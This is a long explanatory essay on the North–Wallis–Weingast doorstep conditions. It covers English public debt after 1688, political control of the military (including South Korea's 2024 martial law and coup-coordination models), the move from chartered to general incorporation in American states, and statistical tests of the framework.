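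After 1688 the king could no longer change the terms of a loan by himself or dismiss judges who ruled against him. Parliament represented wealthy people, who did not much want the government to seize wealth. Parliament also could not easily adopt the king's old methods, because most measures needed the agreement of both Crown and Parliament and the courts were independent. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in the 1730s.

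North and Weingast took these figures as a sign that owners of all kinds felt safer, but acknowledged that they had too little data on the wider economy for a major test. The fall in interest rates was weak evidence even about government debt. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch ones and were no lower than those of European countries that protected property less. Borrowing in London had already become cheaper before 1688. The city government was paying about 4 percent in 1680, although it defaulted three years later.

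Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that interest rates are the wrong measure of lenders' trust in a ruler. Lenders who distrust a ruler mostly refuse to lend, because a higher rate only makes default more tempting, so the amount and length of loans are better measures. Cox, who later developed the violence trap argument with North and Weingast, found large changes in both, and in Parliament's power over the Crown.

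| Measure | Before the revolution | After the revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Value of taxes that Parliament could let expire, as a share of Crown income | 7% (James II) | 69% (William and Mary) |
| New loans that Parliament authorised each year, as a share of Crown income | about 5% (1672–1688) | 75% (1688–1690), 46% (1699–1700) |
| Long-term government debt | none | £29.6 million (1715) |
| Average investment in roads and rivers | £5,000 (1660–1688) | £11,600 (1689–1749) |

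The war with France that began in 1689 gave the government an urgent reason to borrow, but it cannot explain all of the borrowing, because Parliament was still authorising large loans in 1699 and 1700, after the war had ended.

Cox argues that the change gave Parliament control over new borrowing and more control over the king's income. Parliament granted William the customs duties for only six months at first, whereas James II had received most of his revenue for life. North and Weingast thought Parliament had also gained the power to block a default, but Cox points out that if a tax raised too little to repay a loan, either side could cause a partial default by refusing to approve a new tax.

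Cox also thinks the Stuarts mainly threatened Parliament's rights, and threatened private property mostly when it stood in their way. In 1683 a royal court ruled that the city of London had forfeited its charter, as part of a campaign to control who sat in Parliament. The city's corporation was centuries old, but it was not perpetually lived, because the Crown could destroy it. Parliament reversed the judgment in 1690.

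Ordinary property may have been fairly safe long before 1688. The economic historian Gregory Clark examined returns on land, houses and other assets that charities held between 1540 and 1837. If owners had feared seizure before the revolution, they should have demanded higher returns, but he found no fall in returns afterward. Cox objects that kings had little interest in seizing charities' property. Rights to build roads or improve rivers were more exposed because they depended on a grant, which a king could undermine by selling a competing one. Investment in these projects more than doubled after the revolution. This supports the claim that the revolution made property more secure where it depended on political permission, but not the same claim about ordinary farms and houses.

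Ogilvie and Carus (2014), in *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, likewise conclude from their survey of the evidence that secure property rights did not suddenly emerge in 1688. A Parliament that met every year could also threaten some owners' property rights. In 1747 it abolished the hereditary courts of Scottish landowners, though with compensation.

The broad claim of 1989 therefore looks wrong, or at least much too strong. The doorstep conditions require only the narrower claim that the English state began to make financial promises that outlived the people who made them, and the growth of long-term debt supports this well. Secure landed property before 1688 would even fit the theory, in which reliable law for elites comes before perpetually lived organisations.

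### Whether the conditions predict a transition

North and colleagues describe the move from the doorstep to open access as "possible, but not inevitable". They think classical Athens, republican Rome and the Renaissance cities of northern Italy reached the doorstep, but none became an open access order. According to Gray, their theory also requires a tipping point in the number of independent organisations that want impersonal rules. That would help predict a transition only if someone could estimate the tipping point beforehand.

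The theory predicts that no country should sustain open access if any of the three conditions is missing. In principle, one clear exception would refute it. But North and colleagues treat the rule of law and perpetual life as matters of degree. Unless researchers set a threshold in advance, they can always decide that a country that failed had not met the conditions, or that one that succeeded had.

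North and colleagues do not claim to forecast transitions, and their dates for Britain show that the conditions are little help in predicting when one will happen. Britain gained political control of its military at some point in the eighteenth century and opened access around the middle of the nineteenth. An observer applying the conditions in 1750 might have identified Britain as a candidate, but could not have known whether it would open access in ten years, in a hundred, or, like Venice, never.

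## Placing all armed force under one political authority

North and colleagues consider political control of the military the hardest of the three doorstep conditions to meet. It requires powerful people to give up the fighters who protect them, and whoever then commands the single army could use it to take everything those people own.

### Why owners need a unified army and fear it

When several factions have their own forces, every property owner needs an armed patron, and a contract with a rival patron's client may become worthless if the patrons go to war. Suppose a merchant considers lending such a client 100 for a year at 10 percent interest. If there is a 15 percent chance that war will wipe out the loan, he can expect to get back 0.85 × 110 = 93.5, so he does not lend. A single army removes the risk of war between patrons, but its commander might seize the money himself. If the chance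 of that is 5 percent, the merchant can expect 104.5 and makes the loan. If it is 20 percent, he can expect only 88 and is worse off than when the patrons had separate armies.

Impersonal property rights also need unified command, because a court cannot treat all owners alike if some have private armies that let them ignore its rulings.

North and colleagues argue that elites usually refuse to let one faction hold all the weapons, because that faction could take the coalition's whole surplus. The other factions therefore arm themselves. If one faction captures the army anyway, North and colleagues expect a short-lived tyranny, because unarmed groups have no reason to believe the tyrant's promises.

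They do not count such regimes, and their reasoning does not show how long one would last. Owners who distrust the tyrant have a reason to hide their wealth, which makes him poorer, or to look for allies in the army, which makes his position riskier. But if he can stop them from arming, he may survive for decades without their trust.

### Two requirements for restraining the commander

Political control of armed force requires more than a single chain of command. According to North and colleagues, the elite must also agree on what counts as a legitimate use of force, so that a violation provokes a broad reaction, and organisations without weapons must be able to punish the government and the army.

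The first requirement matters because a commander can attack owners one at a time. If he seizes one lord's estate and calls the lord a traitor, the others may treat it as a private quarrel. A rule that only a court can confiscate land lets them recognise the seizure as a threat to them all. The United States Constitution has such rules. It makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress the power to declare war and to raise, fund and regulate the armed forces (Brooks, *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, 2025).

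Companies, banks and churches help with both requirements. They give scattered owners a way to react together, and some of them can withhold money from the army. A hypothetical commander could seize property worth 200, but the owners would then stop paying 60 a year in taxes and loans, starting next year. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, he would lose 60 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 540, so he would leave the property alone. If he also controlled a gold mine that could replace 50 of the 60, he would lose only 90 and would gain by seizing the property. Sudan's army and the RSF both had large incomes of their own, which made this punishment weak.

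### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to defeat a government's enemies is also strong enough to overthrow the government. Political scientists call this the *guardianship dilemma*. Rulers often respond with *coup-proofing*, which includes promoting relatives, moving commanders around and creating rival forces. These measures can make a coup harder but leave the army less able to fight. In the theories that Paine summarises in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, rulers put coup-proofing first unless they expect a strong threat from outside the regime, in which case they choose a competent army.

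Paine adds that an army can betray a ruler by refusing to put down an uprising. Rival forces don't reliably protect a ruler either. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, for example, joined the army in removing Omar al-Bashir. Rival forces also deprive property owners of the unified command that would protect them from civil war.

Some regimes escape the dilemma. Meng and Paine (2022), in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that regimes founded by victorious rebels are usually very durable because their leaders share power peacefully with military commanders. To win battles during a long war, a rebel leader has to give his commanders real authority. By the time they take the capital, they have dealt with one another for years and can believe one another's promises.

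The durability of regimes founded by victorious rebels is awkward for the prediction that tyranny is short-lived, since a rebel victory is one of the clearest ways for a faction to capture a country's armed forces. The explanation for their durability fits the wider theory better, because these regimes last by sharing power with the people who could destroy them. However, merchants and farmers are not part of that deal. The trust that supports it is also personal, so it may weaken when the wartime generation dies. Fighting on the same side does not always create such trust, as the split among South Sudan's former rebels showed.

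### The people who carry out orders

A commander who wants to occupy a thousand estates needs officers to pass on his orders, soldiers to enter the buildings and clerks to change the land records. If enough of them refuse, he cannot use the army to take the estates.

Openly refusing an order is dangerous for the first person who does it. Carrying it out slowly or badly is safer, because a superior may not be able to tell reluctance from confusion. Peasants use the same method against landlords.

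This check fails when the people carrying out an order gain from it. RSF fighters who occupied homes in Khartoum, for example, had little reason to hold back. The check also works poorly when an illegal order looks routine.

### South Korea's failed martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television at 10:28 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He has since maintained that he wanted to warn the opposition-controlled parliament. According to a timeline on the Blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law, about 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances to the National Assembly, and some lawmakers climbed over the walls. At 11:25 p.m. the army chief, Park An-su, became martial law commander. His first decree banned political activity, including the Assembly's. More than 200 soldiers arrived at the Assembly around midnight.

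The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of all lawmakers demand it, so Yoon had to prevent a vote. The Constitutional Court later found, in the verdict translated in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, that he had told commanders to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Soldiers broke windows and entered the main building but did not clear the chamber. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 lawmakers present, out of 300, voted unanimously to end martial law. The cabinet lifted it before dawn.

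The court credited the quick vote to resistance by citizens and to the passive way soldiers and police did their duty. Few openly refused. They came when called and blocked the entrances, but they did not use enough force to stop the vote. A slightly larger or more willing force might have cleared the chamber before the vote.

Yoon's bodyguards behaved in a similar way. They blocked investigators who came to arrest him on 3 January 2025, but offered little resistance when the investigators returned on 15 January.

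The military showed no such reluctance in an earlier operation. The Korea Times (2026), in *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, reports that an appeals court found on 4 December 2026 that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to create conditions for martial law. The flights were meant to provoke an attack that he could use as a pretext. A drone crew could easily mistake their mission for ordinary defence work, whereas soldiers sent into their own parliament could see that something was wrong.

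The courts punished Yoon and some of the people who had helped him:

- **Removal from office:** The Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025 by eight votes to none.
- **Insurrection:** A Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026. It ruled that he had sent troops to paralyse parliament and arrest leading politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). The appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, as EconoTimes reported in *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).
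- **Abuse of procedure and resisting arrest:** In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence. The offences, listed by Kim (2026) in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, included denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation and using guards to resist arrest.
- **The drone flights:** The December 2026 ruling cut his sentence in this case from 30 years to 23. His former defence minister also received 23 years, and the former head of military counterintelligence received 10.

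South Korea met both of North and colleagues' requirements. The rule about the vote was simple enough for lawmakers, soldiers and police to know who was breaking it, and parliament and the courts could impose penalties. In 2009, North and colleagues thought that South Korea had not yet completed the move to open access. Its response in 2024 is evidence that it had at least political control of the military by then, although one night is too little evidence to judge how reliable that control is.

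In this case, the danger came from the elected civilian at the top of the chain of command. The Assembly would probably have lost if the soldiers had been more obedient, yet their obedience would have counted as better control if political control meant only that soldiers obey civilians.

### What coup research finds about coordination

An officer who receives an illegal order, or an invitation to join a plot, has to guess what other officers will do. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, build a model of coups around this problem. Each potential participant gains *b* if he joins a coup that succeeds and loses *k* if he joins one that fails. He joins if

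chance of success × *b* ≥ chance of failure × *k*.

Suppose an officer who joins a coup gets a promotion he values at 1 if it succeeds, and a prison term he values at -4 if it fails. He joins only if he thinks the coup has at least an 80 percent chance of success. But that chance depends on how many others join, and they are making the same guess. The coup may succeed if everyone expects the others to join, and it fails if nobody expects them to.

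The model has only one outcome because each person gets a slightly different impression of how strong the regime is. In the simplest version, where these impressions are almost exact, a coup succeeds only if the share of potential participants it needs is at most *b* / (*b* + *k*), which is 20 percent in the example. An officer who is exactly undecided about joining has no idea how many others will join, so he treats every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. If the coup needs 20 percent, he sees an 80 percent chance of reaching that share, which is the minimum he requires to join.

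| Gain if the coup succeeds | Loss if it fails | Largest share of participants a successful coup can need |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |

Harsher punishment therefore frightens individual officers, and each of them knows that it frightens the others too. By this reasoning, the prison terms in South Korea should make a future president's illegal orders harder to carry out. The Assembly's vote may have had a similar effect on the night itself, by making anyone who kept helping Yoon more likely to end up on the losing side.

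Baker and colleagues estimated the model using data on about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. They found 839 country-years with at least one coup attempt, and a coup succeeded in 45 percent of them. The data do not record how many people took part, so they treated conspiracies as small attempts and coups with popular support as large ones.

| Kind of attempt | Cases | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 198 | 0% |
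| Neither | 559 | 55% |
| Popular support | 82 | 87% |

The pattern fits the idea that participation decides whether a coup succeeds, but the labels make the pattern look stronger than it is. This is because a plot discovered early has no time to attract wide support, and people may rush to support a coup once it is clearly winning.

The full estimates separate what makes a coup attractive from what makes it succeed. Coups were less attractive in countries that were richer, faster-growing or more democratic, and where the regime had lasted longer. In a simulation, a large rise in democracy scores (one standard deviation) reduced the number of attempts by about 7 percent. A rise of one standard deviation in coup-proofing did not change the number of attempts, but it increased the number of successful coups by about 16 percent. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments may adopt coup-proofing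 because they are already vulnerable, so this result does not show that coup-proofing makes coups more likely to succeed.

The study also does not show that strong regimes fail to deter plotters, because its model assumes that an attempt occurs whenever the average gain from success is positive, however strong the regime is. People may not behave as the model assumes. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people facing similar choices behaved as this kind of theory predicts only to a limited extent.

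### Coercion without soldiers

All these checks concern armies. Brooks argues that the military is no longer the only group with the tools of mass coercion, though scholars of civilian control have assumed it is. She lists cyberattacks, artificial intelligence, disinformation, manipulation of financial markets and engineered biological weapons as newer tools. Foreign states, private groups and even a few powerful individuals can use some of them. The military is also less distinct from other organizations, since the CIA and private contractors now do work that soldiers used to do.

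Brooks also describes how little we may learn from knowing that civilians have formal control of the military. Early in his second term, in 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and many other senior officers. That June he sent National Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles to support his immigration policy. Brooks concludes that civilians were firmly in control of the American military, and she finds the change disturbing.

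Her broadest claim, that the military is no longer even the main coercive threat to American democracy, goes further than her list supports. Disinformation mostly works by persuading people rather than forcing them. Taking and keeping a house or a factory still requires people to be physically there.

Money and data are easier to take from a distance than physical property. A hacker can empty an account or lock a company's records, and Burhan froze the RSF's accounts in 2023 just by ordering the banks to do it. So a government could command every soldier in the country and still not control everyone who can seize property. When a seizure takes only a few people to carry out, there are also fewer people who could refuse to take part.

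## From chartered privilege to general incorporation

A government with firm control of its army can still use the law to enrich its friends and ruin its opponents. Around 1800, American state legislatures often did so with *corporate charters*, laws that each created one corporation. Over the following decades, many states adopted *general incorporation*, which let anyone form a corporation by meeting standard requirements.

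### What a charter was worth

A chartered company could own property and go to court in its own name, and it carried on when its members changed. It could also raise money from many investors and limit how much each risked. *Bank Chartering and Political Corruption in Antebellum New York* (Bodenhorn 2006) describes how turnpike and canal companies received the power to force landowners along their routes to sell. One group's charter could therefore make a farmer's land less secure.

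A bank's most valuable right was to issue notes, promises to pay coin that people used as money. Massachusetts banned unchartered banks from issuing notes in 1799, and New York banned unincorporated banking in 1804. Charters could be very profitable while there were few of them. Shares in the first Massachusetts bank were returning 16 percent on their face value by 1791, according to the magazine Financial History (2015).

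Legislators chose who received this profit and sometimes took part of it themselves. *Opening Access* (Bodenhorn 2017) describes the campaign for New York's Merchants Bank in 1805. Six legislators testified that the bank's backers had offered up to 50 shares for a vote and promised to buy them back at $20 to $25 above face value. A single vote could earn a legislator $1,000 or more.

States also sold protection from competition. In 1812 the promoters of another New York bank offered the state $100,000 if it chartered no other bank in New York City for ten years. Maryland agreed to charter no new banks in Baltimore until 1835, and in return the city's existing banks helped pay for a road.

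A charter worked as a political reward only while the legislature refused it to other people. Once anyone could form a bank, competition reduced the extra profit a charter had brought, and bankers owed no party anything for permission to operate. Incorporation still made a business more productive by giving it a legal name, continuity and pooled capital, but it no longer gave the owners a reason to support whoever was in power.

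### The Massachusetts bank war

*Banks, Politics, and Political Parties* (Lu and Wallis 2017) matches the names of Massachusetts bankers with lists of state legislators. The Federalists and the Democratic-Republicans competed for control of the state. Of the 68 bankers listed in 1810, 47 served in the legislature at some point in their lives, including 38 Federalists and only five Democratic-Republicans. The Federalists held about 60 percent of the seats, but their banks outnumbered their opponents' by roughly five to one.

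The people shut out of chartered banking were often rich and powerful. In the port of Salem, a group of merchants led by the Crowninshield family could not borrow from the town's two Federalist banks. For years the legislature rejected their petitions for a bank of their own. When they got one, its first president left to become secretary of the navy, and its second was a justice of the United States Supreme Court.

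The Democratic-Republicans won the governorship and both houses in 1811. They chartered the Salem bank and a much larger one, the State Bank, with three times the capital of any other bank in Massachusetts. The charters of all but one of the 23 existing banks were due to expire in 1812, and the new majority refused to renew any of them. The banks' owners would have kept their buildings and coin but lost the right to issue notes, on which the business depended. The majority could therefore destroy much of the banks' value by letting their charters expire, without seizing any property.

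The Federalists won back the governorship and the lower house in 1812, and the legislature renewed the charters. The Federalists could later have taken revenge on the State Bank, but they instead adopted its terms for their own banks, including a new tax. A law of 1829 placed all new and renewed charters under the same rules. It also gave every bank any new privilege that the legislature granted to one, so a party could no longer favour its own bank without doing the same for its opponents' banks.

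Lu and Wallis think each party had seen what the other could do to its banks after winning an election. They infer this from the laws and concede they do not know how much equal treatment mattered to the Federalists in 1812. If they are right, bank owners became safer because both parties expected to lose office again and neither commanded an army that could prevent it. A party certain of staying in power would have had much less reason to accept equal terms.

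### Why more banks meant more revenue

Massachusetts first earned money from banks as a shareholder. *Banks and State Public Finance in the New Republic* (Sylla, Legler and Wallis, 1987) puts its investments at $1 million, more than an eighth of the state's banking capital in 1812. From 1812 it also taxed banks at 1 percent a year on the capital their shareholders had paid in. Lu and Wallis give the rate as half of 1 percent, but Financial History (2017) also gives 1 percent.

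A state that owns bank shares gains when banks are few and profitable, whereas a state that taxes bank capital collects more when there are many banks. Suppose the banks have $8 million of capital in total, close to the actual figure for 1812, and pay dividends of 8 percent. Suppose open entry then doubles that capital but cuts dividends to 6 percent.

| Source of state income | Restricted entry | Open entry | Change |
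|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends on $1 million of shares | $80,000 | $60,000 | −$20,000 |
| Tax of 1 percent on all bank capital | $80,000 | $160,000 | +$80,000 |

The state sold its shares after the War of 1812. Sylla and colleagues say it did so to pay war debts, while Lu and Wallis stress that the tax was earning much more than the dividends. Either way, the sale removed the state's own reason to protect existing banks from newcomers.

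Lu and Wallis describe the tax as a reform meant to return some of the banks' profits to the public, and they think nobody anticipated how important it would become. The tax supplied over 60 percent of state revenue between 1825 and 1834, and typically half or more of ordinary revenue between 1820 and 1860. Even a farmer who never used a bank had a reason to want more banks, because Massachusetts could stop collecting its general tax on property and persons from 1826 to 1830, 1832 to 1834 and 1846 to 1853.

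In 1830 Massachusetts had less than 5 percent of the country's people but 20 percent of its banks. The table uses Bodenhorn's figures for bank capital per inhabitant in three states.

| State | 1810 | 1830 | 1837 | 1850 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | $14.16 | $31.61 | $54.99 | $37.13 | $54.00 |
| New York | $7.75 | $12.44 | $16.43 | $15.29 | $28.72 |
| Pennsylvania | $7.41 (1811) | $10.84 | $14.86 | $7.43 | $8.80 |

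Pennsylvania owned bank shares and charged large fees for charters, so it had reason to limit the number of banks, and it granted few charters until 1860. The contrast with Massachusetts fits the argument about taxes, but Massachusetts already had nearly twice as much bank capital per head as New York and Pennsylvania before its tax began, so the tax can at most explain why its lead over New York grew to more than three to one by 1837.

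Open entry did not bring many ordinary people into banking. Lu and Wallis conclude that "it was access that only elites took advantage of." Until the late 1840s, almost every Massachusetts bank whose directors are known had at least one past or future legislator among them. Boston's bankers remained about one and a half times as rich as the city's other wealthy taxpayers from 1829 to 1859. Many of the new banks were small and lent largely to their own directors and those directors' businesses, so each well-connected group could have its own bank.

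This matches the order the theory predicts, in which elites first establish equal rules among themselves. At first, those rules can change little for anyone else. When Massachusetts passed a general incorporation law for banks in 1851, only four banks applied under it.

### New York's party banks

In New York, Martin Van Buren's party organisation, which its opponents called the Albany Regency, controlled bank charters for most of the 1820s and 1830s. To reduce bribery, the state constitution of 1821 required a two-thirds vote in both houses for each bank charter. This made charters scarcer, and the state granted only twelve to new banks between 1821 and 1828.

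In 1829 Van Buren's party created an insurance fund, paid for by the banks, to repay the creditors of any bank that failed. Legislators then felt safer approving new banks. An early version of the plan would also have let anyone open a bank, but Van Buren rejected that part because the party would have lost a valuable source of rewards.

Between 1830 and 1837, the lower house received 535 petitions for bank charters, and 53 charters became law. That is about one in ten, although any repeat petitions would make the odds look worse than they were.

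The party also influenced who could buy shares in a new bank. In 1836 about 500 people applied for the 12,000 shares of the Jefferson County Bank. The nine men running the sale, five of them from Van Buren's party, took 250 shares each, and seven other men received 7,695 between them, so sixteen people got 83 percent of the shares. Shares in city banks regularly traded at 25 to 30 percent above face value, so an allotment was almost a gift of money. Even the state's bank commissioners, whom the party had appointed, criticised such sales.

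A financial panic in 1837 helped the rival Whig party win the legislature that autumn. In April 1838 the Whigs passed the Free Banking Act, which let anyone who met set conditions open a bank without a vote of the legislature. Among other conditions, a bank had to back its notes with bonds, which the state could sell to repay noteholders if the bank failed. By 1860 eighteen states had some version of this law.

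The Whigs could have kept the old system and rewarded their own supporters. Bodenhorn attributes their choice mainly to public anger, which had grown for more than a decade before the panic. By then nearly all white men could vote, and many merchants and farmers wanted credit that the party's banks did not give them. The Whigs may also have wanted to abolish a system that their opponents had used so well against them.

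New York fits the theory that elites open access for their own benefit less well than Massachusetts does. Van Buren's party had profited from closed access and gave it up only when defending it hurt the party too much at elections. The governor, a member of the party, signed the act reluctantly.

New York gained about 122 banks in the 1830s. Only about 53 of these had special charters, which suggests that some 70 opened in the first two years of free banking. Another 248 followed in the 1850s. At first, though, the free banking act did more to spread banking among new owners than to increase the total amount of banking. Bank capital per head was lower in 1850 than in 1837, probably in part because of the long depression after the panic.

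Bodenhorn also found that over a third of the first directors of banks founded in the 1790s served in the state's lower house at some time, compared with less than an eighth for banks founded in the 1850s. He takes this decline as a sign that banking was separating from politics. Some decline was inevitable, however, because the number of bank directors grew far faster than the number of legislators. The decline also began well before 1838, so the act cannot have caused all of it.

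### How general laws spread

In the 1820s and 1830s, American states invested heavily in banks, canals and other transport projects, often through companies with special privileges. Many of these investments failed in the depression that followed. Wallis argues that voters still wanted corporations but no longer trusted legislators to choose who could form them. Eleven states revised their constitutions in the 1840s and early 1850s, and eight of them required the legislature to pass general incorporation laws.

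Other clauses in these constitutions protected property more directly. Ten of the eleven states required a general property tax, which assessed all property by the same method and taxed it at the same rate. A legislature could no longer give its friends a lower rate, although it could still raise everyone's. Ten also restricted public debt. Before the state could borrow, voters generally had to approve the taxes that would repay the loan.

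Indiana's constitution of 1851 contained the first broad ban on special laws. The legislature could no longer pass a law to grant one couple a divorce, change one person's name or arrange the sale of one child's land. It had to use a general law wherever one could apply. Most other states adopted similar bans over the next sixty years. Where a state had a general incorporation law but no such ban, a well-connected company could still ask for a special charter on better terms.

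Britain opened incorporation in stages. An act of 1844 let companies form by registering with an official, without a royal charter or their own act of Parliament. Shareholders remained liable for all their company's debts until 1855, when Parliament allowed *limited liability*, under which a shareholder can lose no more than the price of his shares. From 1856 any seven people could form a limited company by signing and registering a short document, though banks and insurers had to wait a few more years.

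In France, a full corporation needed the government's approval until a law of 1867 removed the requirement. The requirement had restricted businesses less because they could instead form partnerships with tradable shares, in which only the managing partners had unlimited liability. A treaty of 1862 had admitted British companies to France, and their competition added to the pressure for reform.

The French case fits the theory awkwardly. North and colleagues argue that a society cannot keep its economy open for long while its politics stay closed. But France's general incorporation law of 1867 came from the authoritarian government of Napoleon III, and until 1901 people in France needed permission to form most associations of more than twenty members. The North German Confederation opened incorporation in 1870, yet the 2007 World Bank paper classes Germany in 1913 as a limited access order.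 Free access to the corporate form is therefore not enough to make an open access order, and it can come decades before open politics.

### How much the laws changed

The legal historian Willard Hurst doubted that general incorporation laws mattered so much. He argued that American legislatures were already granting special charters freely, and that the new laws mostly saved them time. Evidence from Massachusetts supports this, since entry into banking there was open in practice about thirty years before the general law. New York's banks are strong evidence against it, because most petitions failed and party loyalty helped decide which ones succeeded. But banking was unusually profitable and closely tied to politics, so Hurst may be right about many ordinary businesses.

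Early general laws could also be narrow. New York's law of 1811 let five or more people form a manufacturing company without asking the legislature. It covered only certain industries, capped a company's capital at $100,000 and limited its life to twenty years. Anyone planning something larger still needed a special charter, so legislators kept their influence over the biggest firms.

The economic historian Eric Hilt collected the American general incorporation laws for manufacturing companies and found, as Bodenhorn reports, that access opened gradually from early in the nineteenth century. Some states also kept the power to refuse incorporation to controversial organisations. The year a state passed its first general law is therefore a poor measure of when people there could form the organisations they wanted.

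Many people could make little use of these laws. Under the common law, a married woman generally could not own personal property or make contracts in her own name, and states changed this only slowly from the late 1830s. New York's constitution of 1821 widened the vote for white men but required Black men to own property worth $250 to vote. In the South, enslaved people were property, and Louisiana's banks accepted them as security for loans when the state changed its constitutional rules on corporations in 1845.

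## Tests of the framework and its critics

France began letting anyone form a corporation in 1867, under an authoritarian emperor. A researcher who classified countries by their company laws would therefore date open access in France more than ten years earlier than North and colleagues do. Laws are easy to date and compare, but the theory is about who can use them in practice.

### Deciding which order a country is in

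In their 2009 article, North and colleagues describe open access orders as having widespread political participation, elections that select governments, constitutional limits on power and courts that apply the law impartially. A researcher could look for each of these features, or check how easily people can found organisations, but North and colleagues warn that the same institution works differently in each order. In a limited access order, for example, an election may decide only which patron hands out the government's jobs.

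Suppose two countries each register a new company in five days, but in one of them inspectors soon close the company because it competes with a firm owned by the interior minister's brother. An index based on registration times would give both countries the same score. To detect the difference, a researcher would have to compare what happens to firms with and without political connections.

The book contains no statistical tests because, its authors wrote, "no straightforward measures of our concepts exist." They encouraged other researchers to develop some.

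### A test of the doorstep conditions

In *Institutional Transformations, Polity and Economic Outcomes*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn (2012) scored 108 countries on the three doorstep conditions, using 31 indicators from existing databases. For the rule of law among elites, they used limits on the head of government, the independence of the courts and whether elites obeyed court decisions. For perpetually lived organisations, they combined the stability of the political system with how easily people could create independent organisations. Their military score covered political control of the armed forces, military interference in politics and the level of armed violence.

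On the combined index, where 1 is roughly the average for all countries, rich countries scored 1.27, middle-income countries 0.91 and poor countries 0.80. The index correlated at 0.87 with a separate measure of democracy and at 0.78 with income per person. Only countries that scored high on the rule of law for elites were full democracies.

Some of this agreement comes from the choice of indicators. Limits on the head of government are part of what most people mean by democracy, so a score that includes them tends to rise with any democracy index. Impartial courts also protect ordinary people, so the indicators cannot distinguish a country where law binds only elites from one where it protects everyone. Denmark has the highest overall score, although it passed the doorstep long ago.

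The military scores produce some odd rankings, placing Mozambique, Bahrain and Kazakhstan above the United States, and Russia above Spain. Mozambique's former rebels still had armed men at the time and returned to fighting in 2013.

### Separating cause from effect

A country might grow rich because its elites obey the law, or its elites might obey the law because they have grown rich. The relationship between income and the doorstep conditions can run both ways:

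income = *a* × doorstep score + other influences on income

doorstep score = *b* × income + other influences on the score

The data show how much income varies, how much the scores vary and how closely the two move together. These three facts are too few to work out four unknowns: *a*, *b* and the variation in each of the two sets of other influences. Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn therefore divided 93 countries into 57 that European powers had colonised and 36 that they had not. The two groups together provide six facts. If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups, there are also six unknowns, which can be solved as long as the ratio between the variation in the two sets of influences differs from one group to the other.

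The table gives their main estimates of each factor's effect on the others. A larger number means a stronger effect, and "none" means no statistically clear effect.

| Cause | Democracy | Income | Rule of law for elites | Lasting organisations | Control of the military |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of law for elites | 0.31 | 0.36 | | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Lasting organisations | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 | | 0.26 |
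| Control of the military | none | none | none | none | |
| Democracy | | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Income | 0.15 | | 0.47 | 0.25 | none |

The first two conditions, law for elites and lasting organisations, strengthen each other, as the theory predicts, and both appear to raise income and promote democracy. Control of the military seems to follow from other changes without causing any of them. This partly fits the theory, in which elites need the first two conditions before they can safely give up their fighters. But North and colleagues also expected a unified military to make elites obey the law, and Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn found little sign of that.

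These causal results are much less certain than the correlations. The method needs the unexplained variation to differ between the two groups, and it clearly differed for four of the eight variables in the larger model. Two of those four, natural resources and land area, are treated in the model as outside influences. Among the six variables that affect one another, the variation clearly differed only for income inequality and the rule of law for elites. The evidence about the direction of cause between democracy and military control is therefore weak.

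The method also assumes that the doorstep conditions have the same effects in former colonies as elsewhere. If most former colonies are limited access orders while many other countries are open access orders, this assumption contradicts the warning that institutions work differently in the two orders.

When the researchers regrouped the countries by continent, most results held, including the finding that control of the military reduced inequality. The effects of the other two conditions on inequality did not hold. The rule of law for elites, for example, reduced inequality in the first grouping but increased it in the second.

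Another problem is that the theory describes changes within countries over many decades, while the test compares different countries at about the same time. Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn acknowledge this and argue that their sample covers countries at many stages of the transition. But a poor country in 2009 may not resemble Denmark at an earlier stage.

Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn also discuss a finding by Nicolas Meisel and Jacques Ould Aoudia that several Asian countries grew quickly before they made much progress on the doorstep conditions. Strong governments there reduced uncertainty by coordinating investment themselves. Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn reply that such governments could not have set common goals without some rule of law among elites. They may be right, but their reply weakens the test, because these countries scored low on that condition.

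### Did independent organisations come earlier?

Van Bavel and colleagues tested the theory against medieval history. North and colleagues date the first mature limited access orders to between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, in countries such as England and France. They assume that elites founded most lasting organisations and that these depended on the state. Their main evidence on towns is a study of eighteenth-century Lille, which the French king had taken from the Low Countries.

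Van Bavel and colleagues argue that Lille is a poor example, because towns in the region had been far more independent several centuries earlier. From the thirteenth century, many towns in the Low Countries sold perpetual annuities, which promised the buyer and his heirs a yearly payment forever. Investors would hardly have bought them unless they expected the town to keep paying after its current leaders had died. These towns therefore seem to have met the second doorstep condition, at least locally, some 400 years before England began building up its long-term debt.

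Some of these organisations could also fight. In 1302 militias from Flemish guilds, towns and villages defeated a French royal army that included 2,500 knights. The victory strengthened the legal position of guilds and towns throughout the Low Countries.

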